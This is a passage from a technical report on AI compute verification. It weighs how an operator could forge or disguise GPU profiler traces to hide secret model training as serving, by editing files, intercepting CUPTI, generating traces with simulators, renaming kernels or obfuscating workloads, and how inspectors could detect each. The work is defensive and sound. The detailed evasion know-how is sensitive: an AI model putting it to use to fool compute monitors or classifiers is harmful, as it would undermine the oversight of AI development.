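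### How much honest traces vary

Measurements from large data centers give an idea of how much variation an inspector has to allow for.

| Comparison | Variation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU | 0.98–6.46% | Golden and colleagues |
| One matrix multiplication on 2,944–6,808 GPUs | 1.64–14.04% | Golden and colleagues |
| Steps of one training job on more than 64,000 GPUs | Median 19.3 s; 5th and 95th percentiles 17.6 s and 21.6 s | Golden and colleagues |
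| Steps within a slow job, relative to the job's overall slowdown | Median 1.0; 90th percentile 1.06 | Lin and colleagues |
| Whole jobs, relative to an estimate without stragglers (workers that delay the rest) | At least 10% slower in 42.5% of jobs | Lin and colleagues |

The ranges in the first two rows depend on the kernel and the GPU generation. They suggest that a 10% difference from earlier runs on the same chip is worth checking, while a 10% difference between two chips may be normal variation. The inspector can be strict about the timing of large transfers within a server, which Golden and colleagues found to be nearly deterministic. Between servers, the slowest transfers took up to ten times as long as the average.

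Even a generous limit produces many false alarms if the inspector applies it to every record. In the job on more than 64,000 GPUs, 5% of honest steps took longer than 21.6 seconds. With about 4,480 steps per day, an alarm at that threshold would go off some 220 times daily. Medians vary much less. If step times were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the median of 1,000 steps would typically be within about 0.05 seconds of its long-run value. Heat and network congestion can affect many steps in a row, so real step times are not independent, and the inspector would have to allow a somewhat wider margin.

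Slow chips tend to stay slow, so the pattern of variation is also evidence. *PAL* (2024) describes earlier measurements on five clusters with 400 to 27,000 GPUs each, and reports that the differences between chips persisted across times of day and days of the week and that temperature did not fully explain them. Slow chips are also common. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) found that users who requested four GPUs on Longhorn, a cluster in Texas, got a slower one 40–50% of the time. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) gives a range of 22–50% for this across the five clusters. An inspector could therefore time a test kernel on every GPU during a first visit and check whether the same chips are slow in later traces. Random noise added separately to each forged trace would not preserve that ranking.

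Honest delays can also be correlated. Attention time grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much attention work as 32 texts of 1,000. A microbatch with a long text is therefore slow in both the forward and the backward pass. Lin and colleagues took a correlation of at least 0.9 between forward and backward times as a sign that uneven text lengths were slowing a job, and found it in 21.4% of jobs. If the operator declares texts of very different lengths but the forward and backward times are uncorrelated, the trace does not fit the declaration.

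An inspector can also check the machines' clocks. If two clocks' rates differ by 20 parts per million, they drift apart by 72 ms in an hour, which is more than twice the length of the gradient exchange in the example. ByteDance's profiling tool therefore synchronizes the machines' clocks periodically. Because the participants in a collective finish at nearly the same moment, an inspector could estimate the difference between two clocks from the recorded end times, and that difference should change smoothly between synchronizations.

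A trace with too little variation is suspicious too. A kernel that took exactly the same number of nanoseconds in each of 1,000 repetitions would be far steadier than any kernel measured above. But a capable forger could add realistic noise by simulation. Golden and colleagues combined measured kernel times into simulated steps whose 95th-percentile duration was within 5.4% of the real one in all 14 configurations they tested.

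### The operator's other records

Data centers keep many records besides traces. The operator can falsify these too, but different teams and software usually produce them, and customers may have copies of some. A forger has to find every record that conflicts with the trace, and may need help from the people who maintain those records.

**Job logs.** The scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs, logs which job had which GPUs and when. On the ByteDance cluster, each job had exclusive use of its GPUs until it ended. If a cluster works this way, a job's trace should contain no kernels from any other job, and its first and last kernels should fall within the job's logged hours. The inspector can also add up the logged chip-hours for compute accounting.

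**Tokens served.** Most popular serving systems report their activity while they run. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) collects these reports every second, including the numbers of running and waiting requests and the rates of input and output tokens. Suppose a trace shows 200 decode steps per second on one GPU, and the serving system reports 64 running requests. If each request gets one token per step, the GPU produces 12,800 tokens per second, or about 46 million per hour. If the billing records show only 20 million for that hour, the operator has to explain the difference.

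Some differences have innocent causes. Certain serving methods produce several tokens per request in one step. Systems also cache the results of processing text that many prompts share, so input tokens can outnumber the tokens the GPU processed. Profiling also slows the service. *Herschel* reports that, in tests of Hprof, full tracing increased the time per output token by up to 7%, so an inspector should not expect a traced hour to match an untraced one more closely than that.

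An operator could also pad the token count with text that the declared model never produced. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to check outputs against a declared model even though rounding differences prevent exact reproduction. One version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It needed only two output tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The check shows which model produced the tokens, but not which GPU ran it or when.

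Training jobs regularly save checkpoints of their state to disk so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. For the model in the example, a checkpoint with the full-precision weights and Adam's two running averages takes up 96 GB. At four seconds per step, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart should appear about 67 minutes apart. If a declared training job takes 134 minutes between them, the GPUs may have spent half that time on something else. A serving cluster has to read the model's 16 GB of weights when it starts, but it has no obvious reason to write a new 96 GB file every hour. An operator who trains in secret can hide these files, or save them less often and risk losing more progress in a crash.

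## Intercepting the profiler and fabricating its records

An operator who trains a model in secret but has to hand over a trace can falsify it by editing the finished file, altering the records while the profiler collects them, or generating a trace of a serving job that never ran. Consistency checks may expose an edited file because most of the training run is still in it. To detect a generated trace, the inspector needs evidence from outside the trace, since its records automatically agree with one another and include nothing from the training run.

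### Editing a finished file

If the operator deletes the `adam_update` record from the toy training step, they also have to delete the record of the CUDA call that launched it, because the two share a correlation ID. The missing ID would not stand out, since unaltered traces skip IDs too. But `attention_bwd` is still in the file, and the GPU now appears idle for 141 microseconds at the end of every step.

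Turning a whole training trace into a serving trace requires replacing the training records with decode records. In the 8-billion-parameter example, one GPU could complete about 840 decode steps during a four-second training step. If the model has 32 layers and each layer launches ten kernels per decode step, the editor has to replace every training step with about 269,000 decode records per GPU. That is too many to write by hand, so the editor would need a program that generates traces.

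Small edits are more realistic. Suppose a GPU spent 54 minutes of an hour serving and six minutes training. If the operator deletes the training records, the trace has a six-minute hole that they have to explain for compute accounting. If they stretch the remaining records to fill the hour, every kernel becomes 11% slower. Two chips could innocently differ by that much, but Golden and colleagues measured less variation on a single chip, so an inspector with earlier measurements of that GPU would notice. Stretching also shifts some requests by up to six minutes from the times in the customers' logs.

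An inspector can largely prevent this kind of forgery by collecting hashes of the records while the profiler runs. Without those hashes, one engineer who knows the file format could make small edits within days.

### Altering records as they are produced

Hashes can't reveal interception, because the operator changes the records before any other software hashes or signs them. Legitimate software already performs the main steps of interception.

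The first step is to get between the application and the profiler. NVIDIA intends CUPTI for outside developers who write their own profiling tools. With CUDA 11.7, it added a sample showing how to build a library that can trace any CUDA application. The sample only collects records, but a library that holds records in its own memory could also change them before passing them on.

The other step is to change what an NVIDIA tool reports, which software for sharing GPUs does routinely. HAMi is open-source software that lets several containers use one GPU. Inside each container, its library intercepts calls to NVIDIA's libraries, including NVML, and enforces limits on memory and computing time. In an example from the instructions for HAMi's core library, the administrator limits a container to 2 GiB of memory, and NVIDIA's status tool, nvidia-smi, then shows 2 GiB instead of the chip's real capacity.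 That figure is accurate for the container, which can use only 2 GiB, but it did not come from the chip.

According to HAMi's *Troubleshooting* page, programs that call NVML or the CUDA driver directly bypass HAMi's library, and the library's limits do not apply in containers that run inside other containers. An inspector can use such gaps by reading the same quantity in two ways, for example inside a container and on the host. If the readings differ, some software may be changing one of them. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because an operator with full privileges could change both.

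The inspected party could also insert false data below the driver. *Cnuas* (2026) describes a test platform that keeps the driver, the runtime software and the application but emulates the device underneath them. Its timings are analytic estimates that have not been validated against physical systems. This does not show that anyone could emulate an H100 well enough to satisfy NVIDIA's own driver, but an inspector who has verified the driver should also ask for evidence that a real GPU is connected to it.

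None of these tools falsifies kernel records to deceive an inspector, but they show that interception is technically feasible. Cloud providers may have good reasons to run such tools, so an inspector cannot treat every intercepting library as a sign of fraud.

When an operator intercepts the profiler, the records they leave alone still come from real hardware, so the small irregularities are genuine, slow chips stay slow, and launches match executions. But these records describe a training run. If the operator removes only the optimizer update, the regular pattern of forward and backward passes remains. To hide it, they have to replace nearly all the records with fabricated decode records, at a rate of about 67,000 per second on each GPU. The host could probably keep up, since it would have to log just as many for a real serving job, but the operator would need a trace generator that works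 in real time.

NVIDIA's reference lists activity records for memory allocations and CUPTI's own overhead, as well as for kernels and telemetry. An inspector could announce on the day of the inspection which of these a trace must contain. If the operator's software alters only the kernel records, the memory records will still show the large allocations that hold gradients and Adam's running averages.

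Interception has a cost that is easy to overlook. To have records to alter, the operator must profile the hidden training, which slows it down. Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*, found that PyTorch's profiler lengthened training steps by up to 20.04% in a job on 128 GPUs. In terms of throughput, the loss is

100 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2004) = 16.7%.

If the inspector asks for only one minute of tracing per hour, the average loss falls to 0.28%. The same loss applies to an edited file that began as a trace of training.

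The operator's engineers need true traces to find out why training is slow. The operator can either give them machines without the intercepting software or tell them the software is there. In both cases true traces exist alongside the false ones, and any of those engineers could give the inspector a copy.

### Generating a trace of a job that never ran

Engineers often want to know how fast a training job would run on a cluster they do not have. Several research groups have built simulators that predict this, and some of the simulators write out a full trace.

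In *Lumos* (2025), Liang, Kassa and colleagues start from a real PyTorch trace. Their software works out which tasks depend on which others and can then change the job, for instance by adding layers to the model or GPUs to the cluster. Finally, it simulates the new job. A task *t* that runs on a GPU stream or processor thread *p*, and depends on tasks *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, gets these times:

start(*t*) = max(free(*p*), end(*d*₁), …, end(*d*ₖ)) and end(*t*) = start(*t*) + duration(*t*).

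Here free(*p*) is when *p* finishes its previous task. The output trace has much the same form as the original, and no kernel in it can start before its inputs are ready, whether or not the job ever ran.

This undermines the test based on Lin and colleagues' simulator. The simulator applies much the same rule, so its calculation could match a generated trace almost exactly. An unusually good fit is therefore a reason to look more closely, although a forger can deliberately make the fit worse.

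Other tools need less to start from. *Maya* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) runs unmodified training code on a machine without any GPUs. It intercepts the program's calls to CUDA, returns believable answers, and records each operation without performing it. Statistical models trained on benchmarks of real chips then supply the durations. *Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single GPU to time each combination of kernel and input size once, and it simulates the network. Xi and colleagues run a few of a job's processes on real GPUs while a second group of GPUs imitates the rest of the cluster. Their system needs as few as two GPU servers and can emulate a cluster of 8,192 GPUs.

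*Charon* describes a simulator for both training and inference. Inference matters here because a forger in this setting wants a false serving trace, and the other tools' tests covered training. *Lumos* describes its method as also applicable to inference but does not test it there. In *LM-SimBench*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two older training simulators, vTrain and Calculon, on Huawei's Ascend processors.

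| Source | Systems tested | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumos* | GPT-3 models with 15–175 billion parameters on up to 512 H100s | 3.3% on average; 4.2% when predicting larger clusters from a 16-GPU trace |
| Yarlagadda and colleagues | Clusters of 64 H100s and 16 V100s, and a server with 8 A40s | Less than 5% in the headline result |
| Xi and colleagues | Large-scale training jobs | 0.58% on average |
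| *Charon* | Several models and configurations, including a large GPU cluster | Under 5.35% overall; under 3.74% for training on the large cluster |
| Dong and colleagues | Six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model on Ascend processors | vTrain 1.86%; Calculon 8.88% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are averages, others are upper limits, and the groups tested different jobs. For 64 H100s, Yarlagadda and colleagues report in their text that predictions were within 1% of the measured time for about 90% of configurations, but in a figure caption they report 90% within 10%. Even the less favorable numbers suggest a competent team can predict how long a training step takes to within several percent.

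The tools are also small and fast. *Lumos* consists of about 5,200 lines of Python and takes between a few seconds and several minutes to run. Maya's emulator and simulator total about 5,500 lines and simulated a 16,000-GPU job in 25 minutes, though Yarlagadda and colleagues had no cluster of that size to check the prediction against. At these speeds, a deadline of a day, or even an hour, for handing over a trace would not stop a forger who already had such a tool.

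A generated trace can pass every check on the order and overlap of operations. It also stays within the limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth if the kernel durations come from measurements. It is weaker on quantities the simulator leaves out. *Lumos*, for example, does not estimate memory use or energy efficiency, so a forger would need additional models for those records.

The emulators also skip the calculations. Qin and colleagues point out that a program cannot distinguish Phantora from a real cluster unless it checks the computed values. On Phantora those values are junk, and in their example log the training loss is 0.0000 at every step shown. An inspector should therefore ask for results as well as timings. Monfared and colleagues suggest sending the GPU random matrices to multiply, because verifying the product takes much less computation than producing it. A correct answer shows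 that some real chip did the multiplication, but not that the chip was otherwise doing what the trace describes.

### What each fabrication costs

The estimates of engineering effort below are rough. Nobody in the work described here has measured how much effort it takes to forge a trace, so the estimates are based on the size of the research tools and how often CUPTI changes.

| Measure | Edited file | Interception | Generated trace |
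|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | Days for small edits | Months, plus repairs when CUPTI changes | Months, plus measurements to calibrate the simulator |
| Extra chips | None | None | None, or a few servers for measurements |
| Lost training throughput | Up to about 17% while the profiler runs | Up to about 17% while the profiler runs | Close to zero |
| People who must know | One or two | The developers, and probably some performance engineers | The developers, and whoever keeps records that conflict with the trace |

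None of these methods takes enough work to deter a state that wanted to train a large model in secret. The generated trace takes the most work to set up but the least per hour of hidden training, because the operator never has to profile that training.

A missing slowdown may be a clue that a trace was fabricated. If the inspector asks for a trace between 14:00 and 14:10, real profiling should slow the service during those ten minutes, as it did in the *Herschel* tests. If customers' logs show no slowdown, the inspector should ask how the operator collected the trace. This would not prove forgery, because the operator may have used a lighter profiler.

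### Whether more records make lying more expensive

An inspector can make forgery harder by asking for more kinds of record, but this alone may not make it too difficult. Each false record has to agree with all the others, and *n* kinds of record give *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could contradict each other. Ten kinds give 45 pairs and twenty give 190.

The argument is sound for someone who edits files by hand. If they shorten one kernel, they have to move the later kernels in the stream, change the waiting times on other GPUs, and adjust the power readings. Each additional kind of record is another one they could overlook.

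A simulator removes most of this work. It keeps a single account of the imaginary job and derives each record from it, so the records agree. To add a new kind of record, the forger writes one new piece of software instead of reconciling the new kind with each existing one. The forger's work therefore grows roughly in proportion to *n*, while the number of pairs grows with its square. Most of the work goes into building the simulator, and each false trace after that takes very little effort. An inspector who asks only for more records from the same host gains much less than the number of pairs suggests.

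There are three replies to this objection, and they differ greatly in value.

**Simulators make errors.** An accurate total can hide large errors in the parts. Dong and colleagues measured this with a symmetric percentage error,

200 × |prediction − measurement| ÷ (prediction + measurement),

which cannot exceed 200%. vTrain's error was only 1.86% for the whole training step but 136.20% for the communication time that did not overlap with computation. If the error was the same in every case, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about 5.3. Calculon's 8.88% for the whole step concealed an error of 43.34% for individual matrix operations, equivalent to a factor of about 1.6. An inspector should therefore compare a trace with a trusted run part by part and not rely on the total.

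The inspector needs a trusted run to detect simulation error, which is the difference between a predicted execution and a real one of the same job. Real GPUs can differ in speed by more than 3.3%, so a false trace that is 3.3% too fast looks unremarkable on its own. If the inspector can run the declared job on comparable hardware, the error shows up in the median of many steps.

A forger can also reduce the error with more measurements. In another test by Dong and colleagues, vTrain's error was 11.77% when they calibrated it with six profiles and 2.08% with ten more varied ones. Few forgers would have better data than an operator who serves models every day. With enough data, such an operator might do better to re-run recorded operations on real GPUs, which gives real durations instead of predictions. Simulation error is therefore useful evidence against an operator who has to invent an unfamiliar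 job, but much less useful when the false trace describes a service the operator really runs elsewhere.

Real hardware is noisy, but the simulators save work by reusing results. Phantora stores a kernel's duration and reuses it whenever the same operation recurs. Lumos adds layers to a model by duplicating existing ones. For the job on 16,000 GPUs, Maya emulated only eight workers, so each stood for about 2,000 GPUs. If a careless forger handed over such output, the inspector could find exact copies in it.

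Some exact repeats also occur by chance. If a kernel takes 412.6 microseconds on average with a standard deviation of 1%, and the durations follow a normal distribution, 1,000 genuine runs should contain about 34 pairs that match to the nanosecond. A clock with coarser ticks would produce more. If all 1,000 records were copies of one another, there would be 499,500 matching pairs. The inspector can therefore set the threshold far above the number expected by chance and still catch copied records.

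A careful forger would add simulated noise of the kind Golden and colleagues produced. The operator can also find out which chips are slow, since a one-minute test on each of 1,000 GPUs takes about 17 GPU-hours. Reproducing how the irregularities depend on one another is harder. For example, an overheated chip delays the other GPUs in its job. Xi and colleagues consider kernel scheduling and the slowing of hot chips too complex to model accurately.

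A forger only needs to invent behavior that the inspector cannot rule out, which does not require an accurate model of how a particular chip would have behaved. An invented period of high temperature, for example, will pass unless the inspector has separate temperature readings. Noise therefore protects well against copied or hastily generated traces, but it mainly adds work for a state with months to prepare.

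Records the operator does not write are the most valuable check on a forged trace, because a better simulator cannot change what others have already recorded. Suppose a false trace shows eight GPUs each serving 12,800 tokens per second for 30 days. Together they would have produced about 265 billion tokens. If those GPUs were training instead, that text does not exist, and no customer has a log of receiving it.

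The operator might say that the text was for internal use, so no customer would have a copy. The inspector can then ask for random samples and check them against the declared model, as *DiFR* proposes. With enough warning, the operator could generate the samples afterwards, so the inspector should collect hashes of the text while the service is supposedly running. The operator then has to either generate the text at the time, which takes real computation, or submit text from other GPUs, which counts the same work twice and might be detected by compute accounting.

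Software that reports false readings to the profiler doesn't affect measurements from an inspector's physical probe, so the operator would have to disguise the training itself and accept slower progress. Gargiulo and Kulp note that these measurements require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

The value of outside records depends on how independent their keepers are of the inspected party. A company that forges a trace may have to deceive or recruit its customers, electricity supplier and network provider, any of which could expose it. A state can order all of them to cooperate. It may also own the utility and be the data center's only customer, in which case the only records it does not control may be those from the inspector's own instruments.

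## Renaming kernels and disguising the workload

An operator can make training look like serving without inventing any trace records. It can rename the kernels to suggest serving while the GPUs do exactly the same work. Renaming adds almost no overhead and leaves every duration and launch size unchanged. The operator can also disguise the workload by changing the work itself until an accurate trace of it resembles a permitted job. This changes the durations and launch sizes too, and it slows the training down.

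### Where kernel names come from

A kernel's name comes from the source code, and the compiler then mangles it by adding a code for the types of the kernel's inputs. For example, `_Z4HistPiiPfi`, from the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Mangled kernel name in nsight compute metrics output*, stands for a function named Hist with four inputs. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute can print the mangled name, a decoded form or the bare function name. AMD's profiler decodes names by default and leaves out the inputs, according to AMD's *Kernel naming and filtering using rocprofv3*. An inspector who compares traces from several tools should first check that they print names in the same form, or one kernel may look like two.

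According to NVIDIA's reference, all activity records of the same kernel share one name, so a single change in the source code can relabel every launch. Kernels from NVIDIA's libraries already have names. For example, `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` is a matrix multiplication for Volta GPUs that works in tiles of 128 × 64 numbers. To remove such a name, the operator has to use a different kernel or alter the records, which is a form of interception.

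Unaltered kernel names reveal a lot about what a GPU is running. In *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023) identified a model's architecture from a summary of the call counts and running times for each kernel name. Their best classifier recognized all 60 PyTorch models in one test. Its accuracy fell to 61.3% with only coarse readings such as clock speed, temperature and power, and to 52.4% with only the presence or absence of certain kernels and calls. Most of the information was therefore in the counts and times, but the classifier looked those up by kernel name. It would probably fail if the kernels were renamed, so an inspector needs checks that work without names. The experiment also covered only inference, not training.

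### What renaming leaves in the trace

Suppose the operator renames `attention_bwd` in the toy training step to `attention_fwd`. The trace now has two `attention_fwd` records with identical grids and blocks, but one lasted 241.8 microseconds and the other 606.7, about 2.5 times as long. In serving, a longer cached conversation could explain one such difference, but not the same ratio in every step. The two records would probably also differ in register and shared memory use, which depend on the compiled code.

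The second `gemm_bf16` record is harder to pass off as serving. In a forward pass, one dimension of the output matrix is the number of tokens, so the first multiplication produces an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix. The second produces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix because it computes a gradient, which has the same shape as the weights. If it were serving, the batch would have to be 4,096 tokens, each with 4,096 inputs, and the kernel would have run at 334 teraFLOP/s, half the speed of the first multiplication. With 8,192 inputs per token, the speed would be normal, but no layer of this model has that many.

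In the 8-billion-parameter example, renaming leaves these features for the operator to explain:

| Feature | What the training trace shows | What is odd if the label is prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Phases of 0.33 and 0.66 seconds in turn | Every second batch takes twice as long |
| Order | Attention comes before the rest of each layer, then after it | Serving does not run layers backward |
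| Period | An 8 ms burst of memory traffic about every four seconds | Prefill has no such step |
| Memory | About 28 GB per GPU for gradients and optimizer data | The operator has to say what it holds |
| Collectives | Two exchanges of 14 GB per GPU in each step | Separate copies of a served model have no reason to exchange so much |

Memory use is the weakest of these signs. Serving systems often reserve most of a GPU's memory in advance to store earlier text, so 28 GB of use is easy to explain. PyTorch also keeps freed memory for reuse, so CUPTI may record few new allocations after the first steps.

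The best label for disguised training is prefill, because a single overall measure may not distinguish the two. Rahman and Tajdari calculated arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic, for 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them (35.3%), it fell within the range for training, and the prefill of GPT-2 models almost exactly matched training. An inspector therefore has to look at how the work changes over time.

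### The prompts behind a relabeled trace

If an operator labels a whole training step as prefill, the label implies a number of prompt tokens. The step performs 6*PT* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of training tokens. Prefill needs only about 2*P* operations per token, so the same work would process

6*PT* ÷ 2*P* = 3*T* = 786,432 prompt tokens

every 3.9 seconds. That is about 200,000 tokens per second, or about 17 billion per day on eight GPUs. For 10,000 GPUs, it would be nearly 22 trillion per day.

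According to Rahman and Tajdari, training also takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and an operator can change when it uses that energy but cannot avoid using it.

The serving records have to include these prompts. If the average prompt has 2,000 tokens, the eight GPUs would handle about 8.6 million requests per day, or 100 per second. Some operators use separate GPUs for prefill and decode, so a trace with no decoding would not be suspicious in itself. If answers average 200 tokens, two GPUs could generate them all at the earlier rate of 12,800 tokens per second each.

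This arrangement creates traffic that the inspector can look for, because the decoding GPUs need the intermediate results that prefill stores for each token. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, these results can take up 0.52 MB per token in 2-byte numbers, so the eight GPUs would have to send out about 105 GB per second. Many models store less, but even a quarter of that is 26 GB per second, and the transfer should appear both in the trace and on the decoding GPUs.

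The operator could avoid this problem by declaring a service that only reads text, such as one that scores documents for a search engine. The inspector can then ask for the documents, but prompts are much easier to fake than answers. Seventeen billion tokens are only about 70 GB of text, which the operator could copy from the public web without using a GPU. The inspector should therefore require a result for every prompt, such as its score, and check the results with hashes and random samples, as with generated text. To produce genuine results, the operator would have to do the prefill somewhere.

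### Unfamiliar names in honest traces

Undoctored traces also normally contain strange kernel names. AI companies write their own kernels for speed, and compilers merge several operations into one kernel (fusion). A fused kernel may have an automatically generated name that means nothing to an outsider.

Kernels vary between standard frameworks even when nobody disguises them. Anwar and colleagues found that TensorFlow, another framework for AI models, uses largely different kernels from PyTorch for the same architectures. When they trained their best classifier on PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow, its accuracy fell to 51.6%. It recovered to 100% when they trained it on examples from both frameworks. Moving the same classifier between two GPU models also reduced its accuracy, to 42.5–45.3%. An inspector who treated every unfamiliar kernel name as suspicious would accuse many honest operators.

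A fused kernel's name may not show what it does, but other fields in the trace are still informative, because the kernel needs time for all the operations it contains and still has a launch size. An inspector can ask the operator for the compiled kernel and run it on a trusted machine with inputs of the declared size. The inspector should compare the duration, registers and shared memory with the trace, and check that the output is what the declared operation should produce. If the operator refuses to hand over kernels that contain trade secrets, the trusted machine could be in a facility that both sides control.

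A workload may use thousands of different kernels, but the inspector does not have to test them all. The inspector could ask the operator to explain the kernels that take the most time, until the unexplained rest is too small to contain the training that the agreement forbids. This limit should apply to the total unexplained time and not to each kernel, since an operator could split a large kernel into many small ones.

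### How well disguises work

None of these checks would reveal a false label if the operator also changed the work to fit it. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most extensive test of such disguises. Their classifier used NVML readings rather than traces. The nine readings, taken once per second, were GPU and memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host.

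The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses 166 features of each stretch of readings, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls.

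In each of the experiment's five rounds, the researchers designed disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on the new examples. The rounds produced 20 families of disguises. To measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar disguises, the researchers removed one family at a time from its training data and tested it on that family.

| Round | General class of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected by a retrained classifier that had not seen that disguise |
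|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Methods that use several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Methods designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

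Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time in every round. For an inspection, its accuracy on new disguises matters more. Average accuracy on the 18 unseen families from the first four rounds was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the two families from the fifth round. The paper's headline figure of 98.2% is the accuracy over all the data pooled together, where the classifier had usually seen other runs with the same kind of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average for unseen families, which is too high.

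The average detection rate across families can also mislead, because an operator would choose the disguise that works best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. The hardest to detect, at 42.6%, mixed small updates to part of a model into a large amount of inference. An operator who used that method for months would face many tests, but repeated tests might fail in the same way each time.

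The classifier also mistook 3.06% of non-training samples for training. A GPU that only serves inference produces 2,880 30-second samples a day, so at that rate it would cause about 88 false alarms daily. An inspector can require many alarms from the same group of GPUs before acting, or raise the threshold, which would miss more training.

The results for jobs on several GPUs are the most encouraging, because a large model needs many GPUs. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of these disguised jobs, even when it had not seen the method used to disguise them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which the operator must also hide. But they used at most eight GPUs in one server, and none of the fifth-round methods in the table above used more than one GPU. The results therefore don't show how well the classifier would detect disguised jobs on a large cluster whose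 operator had studied the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari have released the classifier so that others can try to defeat it. An inspector would therefore have to train a private version and keep it secret. They do not know whether further rounds against an evader with full knowledge would make the classifier more robust. Their disguises all operated at the PyTorch level, and they did not test custom kernels.

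Some disguises left clues outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180–230 watts during four families of disguise, because the disguises kept the host's processor busy.

### Disguised work in a full trace

Rahman and Tajdari argue that any monitor with more information than NVML provides should do at least as well as theirs. For traces, this is true only if the extra information is genuine. A disguise that mixes training with inference works against telemetry because each once-per-second reading combines thousands of kernels. A complete and accurate trace lists each kernel separately, including those from every backward pass and optimizer update. To get past an inspector who reads traces, the operator must also relabel the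 kernels.

An operator with a large, genuine service could use each GPU for training 10% of the time and label that work as prefill. To train as fast as the original eight GPUs, the operator would need at least 80 GPUs, or ten servers, and the gradient exchange would have to cross the network between them. At 50 GB/s per GPU, each exchange would take about 300 ms instead of 31 ms, although the GPUs could serve customers during the exchange.

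The trace would show these 80 GPUs as constantly busy with serving, but 10% of that work would not be for customers. If the GPUs spent all their time on prefill, each server's records would be missing about 1.7 billion of the 17 billion prompt tokens the trace implies per day. Whether an inspector would notice depends on how precisely serving records match traces of honest work. Full tracing alone slowed token generation by up to 7% in the *Herschel* tests, so a training share of 5% could easily go unnoticed in a short traced period. Even a small shortfall that never averages out should become visible over weeks and thousands of GPUs.

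Mixing training into a real service slows the training, but the other 90% of the GPUs' time still earns money from customers. An operator who already runs a large service therefore loses much less from this disguise than one who has to invent inference work.

### Slowdowns from hiding a model's architecture

Researchers studying model theft have measured some of the overhead of changing a trace by changing the workload. A thief who can read a trace may be able to reconstruct a model's architecture, so several groups have built tools that obfuscate the execution. The tools split layers into smaller ones, insert layers that have no effect or prevent fusion, all without changing the model's output. In an inspection, the model's owner is the suspect, and the inspector has to read the trace as a thief would.

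In *NeurObfuscator*, Li, He and colleagues (2021) measured the confusion with a layer error rate, which is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the thief's reconstruction into the true architecture, divided by the true number of layers. For ResNet-18, a small image model, the rate was 2.44, or 44 changes, while inference slowed by only 2%. Changing a single layer could slow that layer by 14–130%, so the tool searches for the few changes that cause the most confusion within a time limit set by the user.

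Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, found a much larger slowdown for the same tool, averaging 37% on several image models. They also showed how to undo most of the obfuscation by training a translation model on pairs of original and obfuscated networks. Their own tool, ReDLock, makes random changes that are harder to reverse, but it doubles the running time. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023), in *DNN-Alias*, tried to make all the layers of a model look alike, with limits of 20% and 60% on the slowdown.

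The table converts the slowdowns into lost throughput.

| Tool | Source of the measurement | Running time | Lost throughput | Layer error rate | Rate after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | Li and colleagues | 1.02× | 2% | 2.44 | – |
| NeurObfuscator | Ahmadi and colleagues (2022) | 1.37× | 27% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | Ahmadi and colleagues (2022) | About 2× | 50% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
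| DNN-Alias | Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) | Limits of 1.2× and 1.6× | 17% and 38% | 1.7 and 1.96 | 0.9 on average |

These figures are probably too low for an operator who wants to hide training. All the tests measured inference on small image models, and the tools only had to make one forward pass look like another. Hiding training also requires concealing the backward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp's penalties of 28.1–69.3% come from tests closer to that task.

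Some obfuscation may also damage training. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained an image model that NeurObfuscator had altered, it did no better than random guessing after 30 passes through the data. The changes preserved a finished model's output but apparently not its ability to learn. DNN-Alias did not have this problem.

NeuroUnlock succeeded because its developers could use the obfuscation tool to generate as many examples as they needed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier improved in the same way. An inspector who obtains an operator's disguising software, perhaps from a whistleblower, could therefore learn to recognize its output in traces collected long before.

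### What relabeling and disguise cost

As with fabricated records, the estimates of effort are rough.

| Measure | Relabeling | Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | Days to rename kernels; much longer to create serving records that match | Months, with more work whenever the inspector's methods change |
| Extra chips | None | None, apart from those that make up for lost speed |
| Lost training throughput | Up to about 17% while the profiler runs, otherwise close to zero | Roughly 28–69% in the closest tests |
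| People who must know | Engineers who work on the kernels, and whoever falsifies the serving records | The designers of the training program, and probably many of its users |

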